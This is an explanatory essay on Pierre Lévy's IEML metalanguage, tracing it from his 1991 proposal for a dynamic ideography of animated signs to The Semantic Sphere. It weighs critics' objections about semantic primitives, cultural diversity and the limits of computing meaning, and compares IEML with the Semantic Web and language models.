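# Pierre Lévy's IEML, from L'Idéographie dynamique (1991) to The Semantic Sphere (2011)

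## The 1991 proposal for a writing system of moving images

Pierre Lévy, a French philosopher born in Tunis in 1956, writes about how computers affect thinking and shared knowledge. From 2002 to 2019 he taught at the University of Ottawa, where he held a Canada Research Chair in Collective Intelligence. His main project there was IEML (Information Economy MetaLanguage), an artificial language for encoding concepts so that software can compute relations between them. A metalanguage is a language for describing or indexing expressions of other languages. If an archive with a French catalogue and another with an English catalogue both used IEML tags, a program could match their contents by meaning.

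In *L'Idéographie dynamique* (1991), Lévy proposed a script for computer screens whose signs would be moving, interactive images. He called it dynamic ideography. In *The Semantic Sphere 1* (2011), his full account of IEML, he wrote that the invention of the language owes a great deal to this earlier work, at least on the theoretical side. The 1991 book also argues at length about whether a fixed stock of basic meanings is possible, a question that the designer of any language like IEML has to face.

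### Leibniz's script for ideas

An ideogram is a written sign that stands for a concept rather than a sound. For example, a French reader reads the numeral 7 as *sept* and an English reader reads it as *seven*, but both understand the same number. In the seventeenth century, the German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz planned a whole script of such signs, which he called the universal characteristic. Chinese writing inspired the plan, as Peeters (1998) noted in *Fiche de lecture : Pierre Lévy*, his reading notes on Lévy's book. Each character was to represent a simple idea, and combinations of characters were to represent complex ones.

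Such a script needs semantic primitives, the basic units of meaning from which a writer builds all the others. It also needs compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a whole follows from the meanings of its parts and the way they combine. If HUMAN, YOUNG and FEMALE were primitives, *girl* would combine all three, and a machine could work out what *girl* shares with *boy* by comparing their primitives. Fressard (1995), in *La civilisation de l'écrit à l'épreuve de l'informatisation*, a dissertation for the French librarians' diploma, saw the plan partly realised in the formal logic of Gottlob Frege and his successors. But he noted that logicians have never been able to present the axioms of such a language without using ordinary words.

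### The commission

In the late 1980s Lévy spent two years as a visiting professor in Montreal, where he explored hypertext software and helped build expert systems, programs that apply rules drawn from specialists. In one project he worked with people in youth protection on a system for passing their knowledge to novices. He also worked with the Geneva entrepreneur Xavier Comtesse on ways of putting informal know-how into software. When he returned to Europe, Comtesse, Antonio Figueras and Eric Barchechat, with a European Union grant, asked him to consider what a writing system designed for computers could be.

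According to Lévy, people invented alphabets around 1000 BCE to record the sounds of speech, when they had no other means of recording sound. He suggests that a culture with animated images, instant telecommunications and automatic symbol processing might have a use for another kind of writing. He was blunter in a late 1992 interview, the basis of connected's *Trees of Knowledge*, a page in an online newsletter. He said that people who put text and hypertext on a screen are moving material for a static medium to a dynamic one.

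Lévy was open about the utopian side of the project. Dias (2002), in *Plasmografia*, a Portuguese essay on the future of writing, quotes his remark that many technical achievements came from passionate dreams and not from cold market studies. Dias lists the intended uses as two-way communication, reasoning, modelling and simulating many fields of knowledge, and teaching. Lévy expected people to keep speaking and writing in words, and to use the new script where words were inadequate.

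### Actors, repertoires and scenes

In dynamic ideography an ideogram is a small animated object on a screen. Its shape and position have meaning, as with any written character, and so do its movements and changes of form. Lévy called these objects actors because each one responds to its neighbours and to the user according to its own program. According to Peeters, a noun in ordinary grammar corresponds roughly to an ideogram together with part of its field of action, adjectives and prepositions to static features such as colour or size, and verbs to movements. The writer distinguishes subject from object by choosing which ideograms move and which stay still.

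The ideograms for one field of knowledge form a repertoire. Lévy planned for knowledge engineers to create each repertoire by studying how a particular group thinks and drawing up ideograms for its concepts, much as he had done with rules in Montreal. A repertoire is a model of the field, and the screen shows one view of it at a time. The actors interact in what Lévy called an *actilogy*, an animated scene that a reader can run and change. The reader would make new actors or redefine old ones with the ideogram generator, and a second tool, the "director", would stage them.

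A reader could learn the rough meaning of an unfamiliar ideogram from its picture. Its place in a network of related ideograms would show what kind of thing it was, and the software object behind it would list its attributes. Scenes containing it would provide examples.

Lévy also sketched how people would argue in this medium. Suppose a repertoire for a river valley has ideograms for the river, the farms and the fish. A planner who favours a dam adds one to the model, and can present the change itself as a short film. She then argues for the dam by running the new scene, in which the farms stay green all summer. An opponent answers with a counter-scene that keeps the dam but runs the model for several more years, and the fish die out. He could also change how one of the actors behaves and send the altered scenario back to the planner, the kind of exchange Lévy described between connected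 users.

This works well when both sides accept the model and one of them has overlooked a consequence. It helps less when they disagree about the rules inside the actors. If the planner doubts that fish decline so fast, running the scene again won't settle the disagreement, because the result depends on a rate that somebody programmed. The two would have to open the object and argue about the evidence for that rate, most likely in words.

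Lévy based the software design on object-oriented programming, a style in which each unit of a program holds its own data and instructions, belongs to a hierarchy of classes and exchanges messages with other units. This style suits signs that move by themselves. Peeters left out of his notes the third part of the book, on implementation, which he describes as giving "some indications". Accounts from the following decade mention no prototype. In the 1992 interview Lévy was still explaining what would follow "if a dynamic ideography were created", and in 1995 Fressard described a project Lévy was working on. Dias looked for traces of dynamic ideography in the software of 2002. He found the Visual Thesaurus, an animated map of word associations, and several other programs, which he presented as possible fragments and not as the system Lévy had described.

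The closest thing to an application was the tree of knowledge, a computed map of a community's skills that Lévy devised with the mathematician Michel Authier. It used icons and changed whenever a member learned something or a newcomer joined. But it showed only who had learned what, so people could not use it to write about other subjects.

### Why film and software were not enough

Cinema had offered moving images for almost a century without becoming a script. Lévy drew on the film theorist Christian Metz to explain why. A shot of a horse is equivalent to the sentence "Here is a horse", never to the word *horse*. It shows one animal at one moment, and film-makers have no stock of ready-made units for referring to horses in general. Lévy's ideograms, by contrast, exist before the scene in which they appear. An ideogram's appearance can vary between uses, but only within limits strictly set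 by its program. A writer could therefore use the same signs to tell a story and to classify concepts.

Film also records a movement that is already over. Lévy thought the interactive films of the time did little to change this, because viewers could only choose among prepared routes. Users of the ideography would design the routes themselves.

Programming languages have almost the reverse problem. Software acts, and its user can intervene, but the program's movement is not visible. According to Peeters, Lévy held that users still saw only letters and numerals on the screen. That was an exaggeration in 1991, seven years after Apple's Macintosh had brought icons and windows to a mass market, although those icons mostly stood for files and commands and did not combine into statements. Lévy claimed that, among scripts independent of speech, only dynamic ideography would have signs whose movement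 was both pictorial and open to change.

### Mental models, icons and grammar

Lévy's case for reasoning with images rests largely on the work of the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird, who held that people reason by building mental models and seldom by applying the rules of logic. In his account, a mental model is an inner analogue of a situation, built from the premises and what the person already knows. For example, a person who is told that a book is to the left of a lamp and the lamp is to the left of a cup can picture the row and see that the book is to the left of the cup. The person treats this conclusion as provisional and looks for another model that fits the premises but contradicts it. If they find one, they start again.

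Memory is the main weakness in reasoning with mental models, because people can hold only a few simple ones in mind at once. They also have no guide for finding the counterexample that matters. Lévy regarded formal logic as a technology that people invented to get round these limits, though its rules are often counterintuitive. He intended dynamic ideography as an alternative in which the computer would store the models, and the user could inspect and animate them without having to remember them.

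Assumpção and Campos, in *A contribuição de Pierre Lévy para o design de ambientes virtuais*, quote Lévy's appeal to research in which people solved more problems when the data were presented in pictures rather than words. Those findings are a good argument for diagrams, but they do not show that a whole language of animated signs would do better than a diagram with a caption. Reasoning by running scenes also gives up the certainty that logic provides, because after a user has run ten scenes, an eleventh could still refute the conclusion.

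General and abstract ideas are also hard to show in pictures. Nobody can picture a triangle in general, only a particular triangle, and cash flow and justice have no appearance at all. To address this, Lévy drew on Charles Sanders Peirce, the American philosopher who classified signs by their relation to what they stand for. For Peirce, an icon is a sign that resembles its object, though not necessarily in appearance. The parts of a diagram are related to one another as the parts of its object are, and a metaphor works through a parallel with something else. Peirce counted even algebraic expressions as icons. An ideogram for cash flow could therefore be a diagram of sums passing between accounts, and a typical member could represent a whole class. Lévy supposed that every abstract model could be translated in some such way, given certain conventions. Readers would have to learn those conventions,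 as drivers learn road signs, before they could read the script.

Lévy relied on the American linguist Ronald Langacker for his approach to grammar. "The lamp above the table" and "the table under the lamp" describe the same arrangement, yet a listener forms a different mental image from each. Langacker concluded that grammar itself carries meaning and that a language's constructions provide different ways to present a scene. If Langacker was right, layout and movement on a screen could serve grammatical functions. Lévy saw a precedent in sign languages, which use space and simultaneous movement to express much of what speakers express in sequence. Neurological research had also found that the brain's left hemisphere is as essential to signing as to speech. He conceded that signing engages the whole body in a way a screen does not, but hoped gesture control would narrow the difference.

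### The case against a fixed alphabet of meaning

Lévy's proposed script of ideograms for every field of knowledge recalls Leibniz's universal characteristic, which Lévy admired but classed among the utopias of perfect communication. He also included the hope of Jaron Lanier, the virtual reality pioneer, that people would one day communicate without symbols by directly altering what others see and feel. Lévy objected that virtual worlds are themselves signs and run on formal languages. He held that an absolute language, one that would convey thought completely and without distortion, is impossible. He argued that people already think in signs, so there is no raw thought for a perfect code to copy, and that recipients produce a message's meaning by interpreting it in a particular situation, which is largely beyond the control of any language.

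These arguments count against perfect transmission, but they do not rule out a fixed notation whose users expect to interpret it differently. To argue against that, Lévy drew on Langacker's account of natural language, which he contrasted with a linguistics modelled on formal logic. As Peeters summarises the dispute, theorists of the logical school assume that speakers can compose any meaning from a finite set of universal primitives. Langacker held that each field of knowledge divides up its concepts in its own way and so has its own primitives, and that most expressions draw on several fields at once. A hydrologist may associate *river* with a rate of flow, while a property lawyer may associate it with a boundary, and on this view no list of components drawn up in advance will cover both. Lévy concluded that there is no primitive alphabet of meaning and that meaning is not strictly compositional.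 He wanted an instrument that people could use to generate new concepts indefinitely.

Lévy denied that combination alone determines what a scene means, and that one inventory of units could serve every field, a role he later gave to the six primitives of IEML. His position still allowed for basic units. An actilogy consists of ready-made units in combination, and Langacker accepted that a few basic domains, such as space and the experience of time, are irreducible.

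Fressard doubted that this openness required a new script. He argued that natural languages can already produce new meanings without limit, so the ideography's only advantages were speed and ease of handling. He was also unsure that speed was purely a gain, because the slowness of articulate language makes people put their thoughts in order before they pass them on. He recommended using the ideography alongside natural language, which is close to what Lévy intended.

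Each group would build a repertoire of ideograms suited to its own work, so the doctors' set, for example, might not match the insurers'. Lévy's plan included tools for moving between linked conceptual spaces, but Peeters mentions no common code for translating one group's repertoire into another's.

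## From icons to a formal language, and the part played by the Ottawa chair

Lévy soon ran into the lack of a common code again, in a project on education. At the end of 1991 the philosopher Michel Serres, his former teacher, asked him to help with a study of open and distance learning for the French government. The study was meant, in part, to find a way to recognise skills that people acquire outside schools and universities. Lévy and Michel Authier responded with the knowledge trees, whose layout followed the paths a community's members had taken in learning their skills, rather than an order fixed in advance, as in a school curriculum.

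In Peters (2015), *Interview with Pierre A. Lévy, French philosopher of collective intelligence*, Lévy called the proposal utopian and recalled that the government refused it. He and Authier developed the software commercially instead. According to the biography published by INTLEKT, a metadata company Lévy later founded, the firm was Trivium, and he was a founder, board member and adviser from 1992 to 1998.

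The software could calculate how close two skills were only within one community. A hospital's tree and a shipyard's tree had no common background for comparison. Each tree also showed only the skills that somebody already had, so it could not show which skills the community lacked.

### Sign, being and thing

Lévy looked for a common background in the trivium (grammar, dialectic and rhetoric), which formed the basis of a liberal education from antiquity to the Middle Ages. He thought it too narrow because all three arts deal with signs. It left out technology and treated relations between people only indirectly.

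By Lévy's account, a 1990 article by the French linguist François Rastier showed him how to widen it. The article dealt with the semiotic triad, which distinguishes a signifier, the concept it signifies and the thing it refers to. The words *apple* and *pomme* are different signifiers for the same concept, and the referent is the fruit itself. Lévy renamed the three terms sign, being and thing. "Being" stands for the interpreter, because he held that a concept can exist only for a mind. In *IEML*, a preprint that accompanied the launch of the language's website, Lévy (2006) stressed that these are functions, not kinds of object, so a doctor is a being when she interprets a chart and a thing when her colleagues talk about her.

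Crossing the triad with the trivium gave a table of nine kinds of skill. Lévy took rhetoric to mean the ability to get things done, so rhetoric applied to beings became leadership, and rhetoric applied to things became engineering. Dialectic applied to beings covered negotiation and contracts. Each skill in a knowledge tree could then have a profile showing how strongly it drew on each of the nine cells. In a firm with many engineers but nobody able to negotiate, the cell for negotiation and contracts would be nearly empty. Somebody still had to judge each skill's profile, but communities could now compare their profiles in the same terms.

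### Nine cells named afterwards

Lévy next put sign, being and thing on both axes of the table. Each of the nine cells now held an ideogram in which one term "envelops" another, or a second instance of itself. He called these ideograms archetypes.

| Enveloped term | Sign as envelope | Being as envelope | Thing as envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sign** | Thought | Language | Memory |
| **Being** | Society | Affect | World |
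| **Thing** | Truth | Life | Space |

Lévy read the cell in which a thing envelops a sign as Memory, as when somebody carves a word in stone. He read the cell in which a sign envelops beings as Society, as when a flag, a totem or a law unites a group of people. In the cell he read as Truth, a statement envelops a fact.

Lévy generated the signs for the cells by a rule and then asked what each could mean, a step he called deciphering. Designers of ordinary symbol systems start with a concept and invent a sign for it. Lévy let the form of each ideogram guide him, tried to cover as many dimensions of meaning as possible, and ruled out any reading that made one concept more fundamental than the others. Working in this order helps with computing because the relations between cells exist before the names do. A program can detect that Memory and Language both have an enveloped sign without using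 either word. Lévy chose the names by his own judgement and accepted that someone else would have chosen different ones.

In 1991 Lévy had denied that there was a primitive alphabet of meaning, and in the preprint he offered a way round the difficulty. He wanted a network of all possible concepts that privileged none of them, and he concluded that only an analysis of meaning itself could generate it. Sign, being and thing are therefore roles that, on his view, every act of meaning involves, rather than ingredients of concepts in the way that HUMAN and YOUNG are ingredients of *girl*. He presented the nine archetypes as equally valid starting points for rival philosophies, with Thought for the idealists, Space for the materialists and Affect for Freud.

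This answers part of Ronald Langacker's case against universal primitives. The hydrologist's *river* and the property lawyer's *river* both involve a sign, an interpreter and a referent, however differently the two professions divide up their subjects. But because both involve all three, the triad alone is not enough to distinguish them. That would require longer combinations and the names people gave those combinations.

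### Virtual and actual

From 1992 to 2002 Lévy spent many hours combining the archetypes. He worked with icons in spreadsheets, databases and drawing programs, and avoided word processors so that the languages he knew would influence him as little as possible. The order of the archetypes mattered, so Society enveloping Memory gave History, while Memory enveloping Society gave Tradition.

After a few years Lévy decided that the triad needed a two-term counterpart, and added the virtual and the actual, which brought his primitives to five. He also explored this pair in his 1995 book *Qu'est-ce que le virtuel?*. The virtual covers possibilities, problems, abilities and general types, which have no position in space or time. The actual covers particular individuals and events, which have one. Skill in baking is virtual, for example, and this morning's loaf is actual. Lévy associated the new pair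 with action and verbs, and the triad with representation and nouns.

### The Ottawa chair

Lévy took up his Canada Research Chair in 2002, and he named the federal programme behind it as his main source of funding for IEML from that year. He also received two grants from Canada's Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council. According to the INTLEKT biography, he directed the chair until 2016 and received an Ontario award for his collective intelligence project in 2002.

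The chair's stated purpose was broader than creating a new language. A passage Peters reproduces defines collective intelligence as the capacity of communities to cooperate intellectually in creating and inventing, and calls for research into how digital networks can expand it. IEML does not appear in that passage, but Peters's own introduction describes Lévy's research at the chair as the design of a universal system for addressing documents by meaning.

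Lévy credited the chair with letting him work in one direction for eight uninterrupted years. Through it he also met people with skills he lacked. Andrew Roczniak, an engineer whose computer science thesis he co-supervised, helped him with the mathematics for almost seven years. Michel Biezunski and Steve Newcomb, who had created Topic Maps, a standard for indexing information by subject, programmed a first hypertext version of the dictionary. They also wrote successive versions of the parser, the program that checks whether an expression follows the rules. Work on the mathematics began in 2003, the year after Lévy arrived, which supports his view that the post was decisive.

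When he began work in Ottawa, Lévy did not yet think he could create a language with the nuances of natural ones. He planned something like postal codes for collective intelligences, which would place a community within a few broad zones of meaning, as a postal code places a house in a district without describing the house. He drew up six zones by applying the virtual and the actual to each member of the triad. Knowledge, wants and powers were the virtual qualities of a community, and documents, social roles and equipment were the actual ones. The nine kinds of skill from his work on the knowledge trees reappeared under powers. He then studied what each zone contributed to the other five, and began to think of these exchanges as an information economy, the phrase that gave IEML its name.

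The repertoire of icons grew unwieldy, even after Lévy's wife, the artist Darcia Labrosse, gave him lessons in graphic design. He also wanted users to be able to type the language on a keyboard, and he knew that images have different connotations in different cultures. So he replaced the icons with letters, at about the time he began to aim for a complete language with verbs, cases and prepositions. Machines could process the letters easily, but the language lost the pictures and movement that had defined dynamic ideography. Users could still choose a visual form for the signs.

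### The version of May 2006

The preprint describes five levels of expression, each built by combining units from the level below.

| Level | How a unit is formed | Possible units |
|---|---|---|
| Elements | The five primitives | 5 |
| Events | Two elements in order | 25 |
| Relations | Two events in order | 625 |
| Ideas | One, two or three relations in order | About 240 million |
| Phrases | One, two or three ideas in order | About 10²⁵ |

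Capital letters stand for the elements and small letters for the events, with vowels for verbs and consonants for nouns. The event *u*, which leads from the actual to the sign, means "to state", and *a*, from the actual to being, means "to commit oneself". Together they form the relation *ua*, "to promise". Other names are harder to follow, such as *wowo*, which means "to be born" although the event *wo* means "to reflect". Lévy acknowledged that readers often could not work out a meaning from the parts alone and would need to look at the expression's whole table.

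Lévy also gave every expression a numerical address, so that software could measure distances between meanings. One scale ranks the primitives by how "substantial" they are: virtual 1, actual 2, sign 3, being 4 and thing 5. An event's score is the sum of its two elements. Memory, made of sign and thing, scores 8, and Space, made of thing and thing, scores 10, so the distance between them is 2. Affect, made of being and being, also scores 8, so its distance from Memory is 0. On another scale, which compares only the first element of each pair, Memory and Affect are one step apart. A phrase has positions on 200 such scales, and the user chooses which to apply. The arithmetic is exact, but it measures closeness within Lévy's ordering of the primitives. Whether that matches what people mean by a close relation depends on the ordering and the names.

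By May 2006 Lévy and his colleagues had described only a little over a thousand of the ideas, or about one in 240,000. Elsewhere in the preprint he said the dictionary had a few hundred lexical units. The editing and indexing tools were prototypes or plans. He called IEML a research programme that would need many partners.

In the preprint, Lévy wanted the language to address digital data by meaning, coordinate the human sciences and inform human development. He argued that physicists and chemists can disagree about theories because they share units and coordinates, whereas scholars of society often cannot agree on what the dispute is. IEML would give these scholars a common notation, but it would not extend to the natural sciences, which already had their own.

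The ultimate goal was human development. Governments and agencies collect figures on health, education, prosperity and human rights separately and by different methods, which makes it hard to trace how these affect one another. Lévy proposed to index all the figures in IEML so that researchers could build models across the whole field. Common tags would help a researcher find a country's school and hospital statistics together, but they would not correct for differences in how agencies had counted literacy.

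### Semantic interoperability

All three aims depend on semantic interoperability, the ability to link and process data by meaning when people have classified them in different languages and schemes. Lévy listed the obstacles in *Opening the semantic space in the service of collective intelligence*, a 2007 paper for a Brazilian journal of health communication. People wrote in many languages, and libraries still used incompatible catalogues designed for print. Specialists had produced many ontologies, formal descriptions of the concepts in a field and the relations between them. Engineers had no general method for handling the meaning of documents.

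By then Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, was already coordinating work on the Semantic Web, a set of standards for describing data so that software can draw inferences from them. Lévy thought these standards necessary but insufficient. They express the relations between concepts in logic but still label the concepts in ordinary words. A computer can work out the value of 352 from its digits and their positions, but it can't learn anything about rivers from the letters of *river*. Ontologies also conflict, because each reflects the practices and philosophy of its makers. General ontologies meant to unite the rest, such as Cyc and SUMO, have the same weakness, and there are several of them. Lévy therefore proposed IEML as a further layer, whose expressions would be written inside the Semantic Web's tags.

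He set three requirements for a system of semantic coordinates:

- Each distinct concept has a unique address.
- The system is open to any concept and any relation between concepts, from any culture, without privileges or exclusions.
- Software can perform mathematically defined operations on the addresses, such as combining sets of them, ranking them, measuring distances and drawing inferences.

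Lévy wrote that IEML made it possible to build a system meeting all three. The rules of combination ensure that every expression is distinct, but two teams could still give the same concept different expressions, so unique addresses would also require an agreed dictionary. Lévy recognised that no program could deduce the names of ideas and phrases, and asked that the names follow the symmetries of the code, generate many concepts from few symbols and reflect their components as far as possible. By then he had named all 625 relations and more than 1,000 ideas in French and English, mostly from the humanities, and in April 2007 he opened a wiki where other specialists could add more. Openness to every culture would depend on who joined in. One early member of the initiative was BIREME, a health information centre in Brazil.

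Comparing numerical addresses was already simple, but much of the mathematics for computable operations was still to come. In *The Semantic Sphere*, Lévy dated his main work on linking expressions into networks, and on proving that software could compute those links, from 2008. He completed the formalisation only in 2010. While doing so, he found that he had unintentionally created what linguists call a regular language, one whose valid expressions a machine with a finite number of internal states can recognise. He also replaced the mixture of pairs and triplets with a single three-part pattern, and added a sixth primitive to mark empty places.

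## Where the claim to compute meaning is disputed

In *The Semantic Sphere*, Lévy wrote that he had solved the problem of encoding concepts so that software could calculate with them. Each valid IEML text, called a USL (Uniform Semantic Locator), serves as the address of one concept. When two concepts are related in meaning, their addresses are supposed to be related in form, in a way that a program can work out. One of the most serious objections to this claim comes from Lévy's own 1991 book, *L'Idéographie dynamique*.

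### From no alphabet of meaning to six primitives

Lévy had denied in 1991 that meaning has a primitive alphabet, yet twenty years later he built all of IEML from six primitives.

Lévy could reconcile the two positions because his 2006 preprint called IEML a convention, an artefact rather than a natural object. A person can deny that minds contain an alphabet of meaning and still design one, just as surveyors can agree on the metre without finding it in nature. This rebuts the charge of inconsistency, but not Langacker's practical point that no list of parts drawn up in advance will suit every field.

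The lowest levels of IEML give some support to Lévy's 1991 position, since he admits that the parts of a dictionary word often do not reveal its meaning. At these levels, the primitives serve to classify words, and a person chooses what each word means.

Lévy later moved most composition up to the level of words. In an essay of about 2017, he limited the dictionary to 3,000 words, and in *Symbolism, Digital Culture and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an invited essay for the education journal *RED*, he claims that people can construct any concept from these words by simple, universal rules. This is easier to believe than composition from six primitives. Longman's dictionary for learners of English explains its entries with about 2,000 common words. But its definitions are paraphrases, and two lexicographers will paraphrase the same word differently. Similarly, two hydrologists who share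 a dictionary could encode *aquifer* differently, one as rock that holds water and the other as a source for wells, which would give one concept two addresses in IEML.

By 2019 Lévy expected communities of experts to write much of the vocabulary, starting from the "conceptual skeleton" of their field. This is close to the separate repertoires of 1991, except that every group would now share a grammar and a basic dictionary. *Langage naturel et automatisation de la pensée* (2022), Ngo Nkot Penda's master's thesis in philosophy from Yaoundé, quotes a passage in which Lévy wrote that he had not finished mapping meaning and that the task would probably never end.

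An experiment could determine how much of Lévy's 1991 objection to a fixed stock of words still holds. Several teams would independently encode the same fifty technical concepts in IEML, and other people would then try to decode the results. If the teams mostly chose the same addresses, a fixed stock of words would be enough for IEML's purposes, but if they seldom did, the objection would be correct.

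### What the dictionary contributes

Lévy agrees with the many people who object that a computer cannot understand anything. In chapter 8 of *The Semantic Sphere*, he gives machines three jobs and leaves the understanding to people. The jobs are processing IEML texts, converting those texts to and from networks that people can read in their own languages, and transforming and measuring the networks. He uses "computation of meaning" mainly to refer to the formal structure of the texts and networks, the distances that software can calculate from that structure, and translation to and from natural languages.

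Samuel Szoniecky, an information scientist at Paris 8 who contributed to IEML, doubted that formal structure could capture meaning. *Le langage du Web du symbolique à l'allégorique* (Szoniecky, 2011) begins with the original Greek symbol, a piece of clay that two parties to a contract broke in half. Matching halves prove that the parties made an agreement but don't show its terms. Szoniecky argued that formal languages have the same limit. They are very good at checking that forms match, but people have to keep renewing their consensus about meaning.

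He also appealed, less convincingly, to Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem shows that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic leaves some statements neither proved nor refuted. It has no direct bearing on whether a code can index concepts.

The clay token does apply to IEML. The dictionary has a word for *justice*, written with the letters k, o, n and o. Suppose an editor swapped its French and English translations with those of a word for *cheese*. Software would compute the same links and distances as before, so *justice* would appear among the dairy products, and no one could find the mistake from the algebra alone.

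Lévy could reply that latitude and longitude don't contain the names of towns either. Lévy also arranged the dictionary's words in tables. This limits the damage, because words in the same row share a component and he tried to give them related names. A reader would soon notice cheese among the legal terms, but the error can't be detected without a reader. The computed relations are relations of meaning only to the extent that the people who wrote the dictionary kept the names consistent with the forms.

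Researchers could check IEML's computed distances between concepts by asking people who have never seen the language to rate how close pairs of concepts are, then comparing the results. In 2019 Lévy planned a similar check using word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program derives from the contexts in which words appear. He would use them to find cases where similar USLs labelled very different articles. A statistical method would thus help to check the code, although in 2011 he had insisted that no system of semantic coordinates could be based on statistics.

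Another objection is that meaning depends on context. Lévy agreed, but replied that his model formalises context at the levels of the language, the utterance, the act of uttering it and the surrounding narrative. He planned to answer the objection fully in the general conclusion, in a second volume of *The Semantic Sphere*. He also planned to use that volume to define the networks mathematically and prove that software can generate, transform and measure them. In the meantime, he referred readers to a 2010 text.

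The missing definitions matter because Lévy calls the set of USLs a transformation group, and in mathematics every transformation in a group has an inverse that undoes it. He mentions union, intersection and difference as operations on USLs. A program can undo the exchange of one primitive for another, but it cannot recover two sets from their union alone. Volume 2 was the place to define exactly which operations form the group.

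In his 2025 essay, Lévy cites the 2011 book and a 2024 article, *Semantic Computing with IEML*, but no second volume. He and Andrew Roczniak wrote another formalisation in 2015, but by 2019 Lévy considered it outdated because the language had changed. That year he described IEML as having characters of up to five morphemes, words of up to three characters, and then sentences and "super-sentences". He presented the formal account of this structure as future research, which the Brazilian physicist Wilson Simeoni Junior had volunteered to lead.

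A proof about one grammar does not automatically hold for its successor. To resolve the mathematical part of the dispute, Lévy or his colleagues would have to settle on one version of the language and publish its definitions and proofs for others to check.

### One code for every culture

Ngo Nkot Penda quotes the philosopher Jean-Michel Besnier, who called IEML a utopia, an attempt to totalise meaning that would end in absurdity if anyone completed it. She also reports that Pierre Moeglin, another French critic, feared that a language becomes universal by losing its substance and is finally replaced by calculation, without any point of view. Moeglin's title suggests that he was writing about Lévy's *La Machine univers* (1987), so his criticism probably applies to IEML only by extension. Ngo Nkot Penda calls IEML a luxury, inaccessible to people who cannot afford a computer or have not learned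 to use one. She sees putting a natural language in the service of a metalanguage as a form of cultural uprooting.

Lévy answered the concern about diversity by pointing to the symmetries of the code, which put all possible points of view on an equal footing and which users can combine as they like. In *The Semantic Sphere*, two communities can attach different USLs to the same web page and value it in opposite ways, since each community decides what counts as good or bad. Besnier's charge of totalising meaning does not fit this well, because Lévy wanted to give rival interpretations addresses and let users choose between them.

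He also argued that pixels and digital sound had not standardised pictures or music. That is broadly true, but the comparison is too favourable to IEML, because anyone who encodes a concept in IEML has to classify it first. A camera records the light at each point whatever is in the picture, and more pixels bring the image closer to the original.

MIDI, the standard that electronic instruments have used since 1983, is a closer comparison. It records music as notes, each with a number, a start and an end. This works well for a piano but poorly for a singer who slides between pitches, a limitation that Jaron Lanier has criticised. MIDI made some kinds of music easier to produce than others, although musicians found ways to bend its notes and music did not all become alike. A dictionary of 3,000 concepts could similarly make some ideas easier to express than others.

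The choice of languages could add to the effect. The dictionary had translations in French and English in 2011, and still had only those two in 2025. They are the official languages of Cameroon, where Ngo Nkot Penda was writing and where people speak more than two hundred others. Speakers of one of those other languages could test Lévy's reply by building a lexicon for a subject of their own, such as kinship or land rights. If the existing words were enough, the code would be as open as he says, but if the speakers had to keep adding basic words, the dictionary would lack distinctions they need.

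### Opaque identifiers and language models

Lévy's case for a designed code starts from the view that computers should augment human intelligence, not replace it. In chapter 8, he sides on this point with Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. Lévy thought a computer that wins at chess has no more surpassed humans than a car has surpassed the person it carries. His work on expert systems had supported this view. When he turned experts' know-how into rules, they examined their own decisions explicitly for the first time and improved their methods. The finished systems served as checklists and training aids.

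This is a choice of aims, so evidence can't settle it. The choice also doesn't favour IEML in particular, since people can use a search engine or a language model to extend their own thinking too.

Lévy's technical argument is that statistics and logic are necessary but not sufficient. Claude Shannon's statistical measure of information depends on how improbable a message is, not on whether it matters to anyone. Logic carries truth from premises to conclusions, but people also use language to promise, give orders and make metaphors. Lévy concluded that semantic coordinates need an algebra, and that people could then run better statistics over it.

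He was right about Shannon's measure, but statistics has other uses. *Doctor* and *physician* appear in similar sentences, so a program that has processed enough text will place them close together without being given a definition of either.

Lévy's dispute with the Semantic Web is about identifiers. By Lévy's account, Tim Berners-Lee holds that web addresses should be semantically opaque, so that a program cannot extract any information about a thing from the characters in its address. Lévy wanted addresses that software could analyse. In 2025 he explained that, with opaque addresses, the builders of a knowledge graph, a network of concepts and stated relations, have to define each relation one at a time, and a graph from another field will not share their definitions.

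Opaque identifiers, however, do not need to change when a classification does. When astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet in 2006, a database with an opaque identifier for Pluto needed only a new description. If the identifier had contained PLANET, the database's owners would have had to change every tag or keep an outdated classification. Lévy's plan to combine IEML with the Semantic Web would let a database keep both kinds of identifier.

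Szoniecky and Lévy drew different lessons from the Semantic Web. In 2001 its founders expected machines to "understand" data, but by 2009 Berners-Lee was describing a web of linked data. Szoniecky saw this as a retreat and a sign that symbolic languages alone lead to a dead end. Lévy blamed the project's problems on incompatible ontologies and its roots in older AI, and thought a better symbolic language would solve them.

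Szoniecky's remedy was an "allegorical" language of living images. In his demonstration, tags from one person's bookmarks rain from a cloud onto compost made of another person's tags. Where a raindrop meets an identical tag, a plant grows, and the bookmarked pages are its fruit. He admitted that matching two lists of tags is easy, but he wanted users to watch knowledge take shape and, eventually, tend it by hand. His language is closer to Lévy's moving ideograms of 1991 than IEML is, although he still planned to use IEML for precise descriptions.

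Szoniecky pursued the idea in his doctoral thesis on a symbolic language for collective intelligence, completed at Paris 8 in 2012. He returned to the subject in *Écosystème de connaissances* (2018), which has sections on the search for a perfect language and on IEML.

Language models are a more serious rival to IEML. They learn numerical representations of words from text, and can match *river* with *rivière* without a hand-built dictionary. That is much of what Lévy had wanted IEML to do for archives in different languages. In the essay of about 2017, he dismissed purely statistical language processing as "stochastic parroting" and proposed adding IEML to it, under the name "deep meaning". In 2025 he credited neural models with drawing together the world's digital memory on demand, but argued that they do not understand time, causality or space. The two books he cites for this are from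 2019, and models have advanced a great deal since then.

Lévy's argument for transparency has held up better. He maintains that people still need symbolic models because these represent knowledge explicitly, so users can inspect it and ask for reasons. Users can't tell from the numbers inside a language model why two ideas are close, and those numbers change when a company trains a new version, while a USL could stay the same for decades.

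Lévy now proposes to combine the two. In the 2025 essay, neural models translate ordinary language into IEML, so nobody has to learn it, and prompts pass through IEML without users seeing it. This would partly answer Ngo Nkot Penda's complaint about access, but it leaves the hardest step, translation, to the language model. A model that reliably chooses the right USL can already make the distinctions that the USL records, and if it chooses the wrong one, the exact calculations start from a mistake. IEML could still be useful when the model chooses correctly, much as written numerals help people who can already count, because anyone could repeat the calculation and check each step. But its users would have to show that the calculations give them something they could not get from the model directly.

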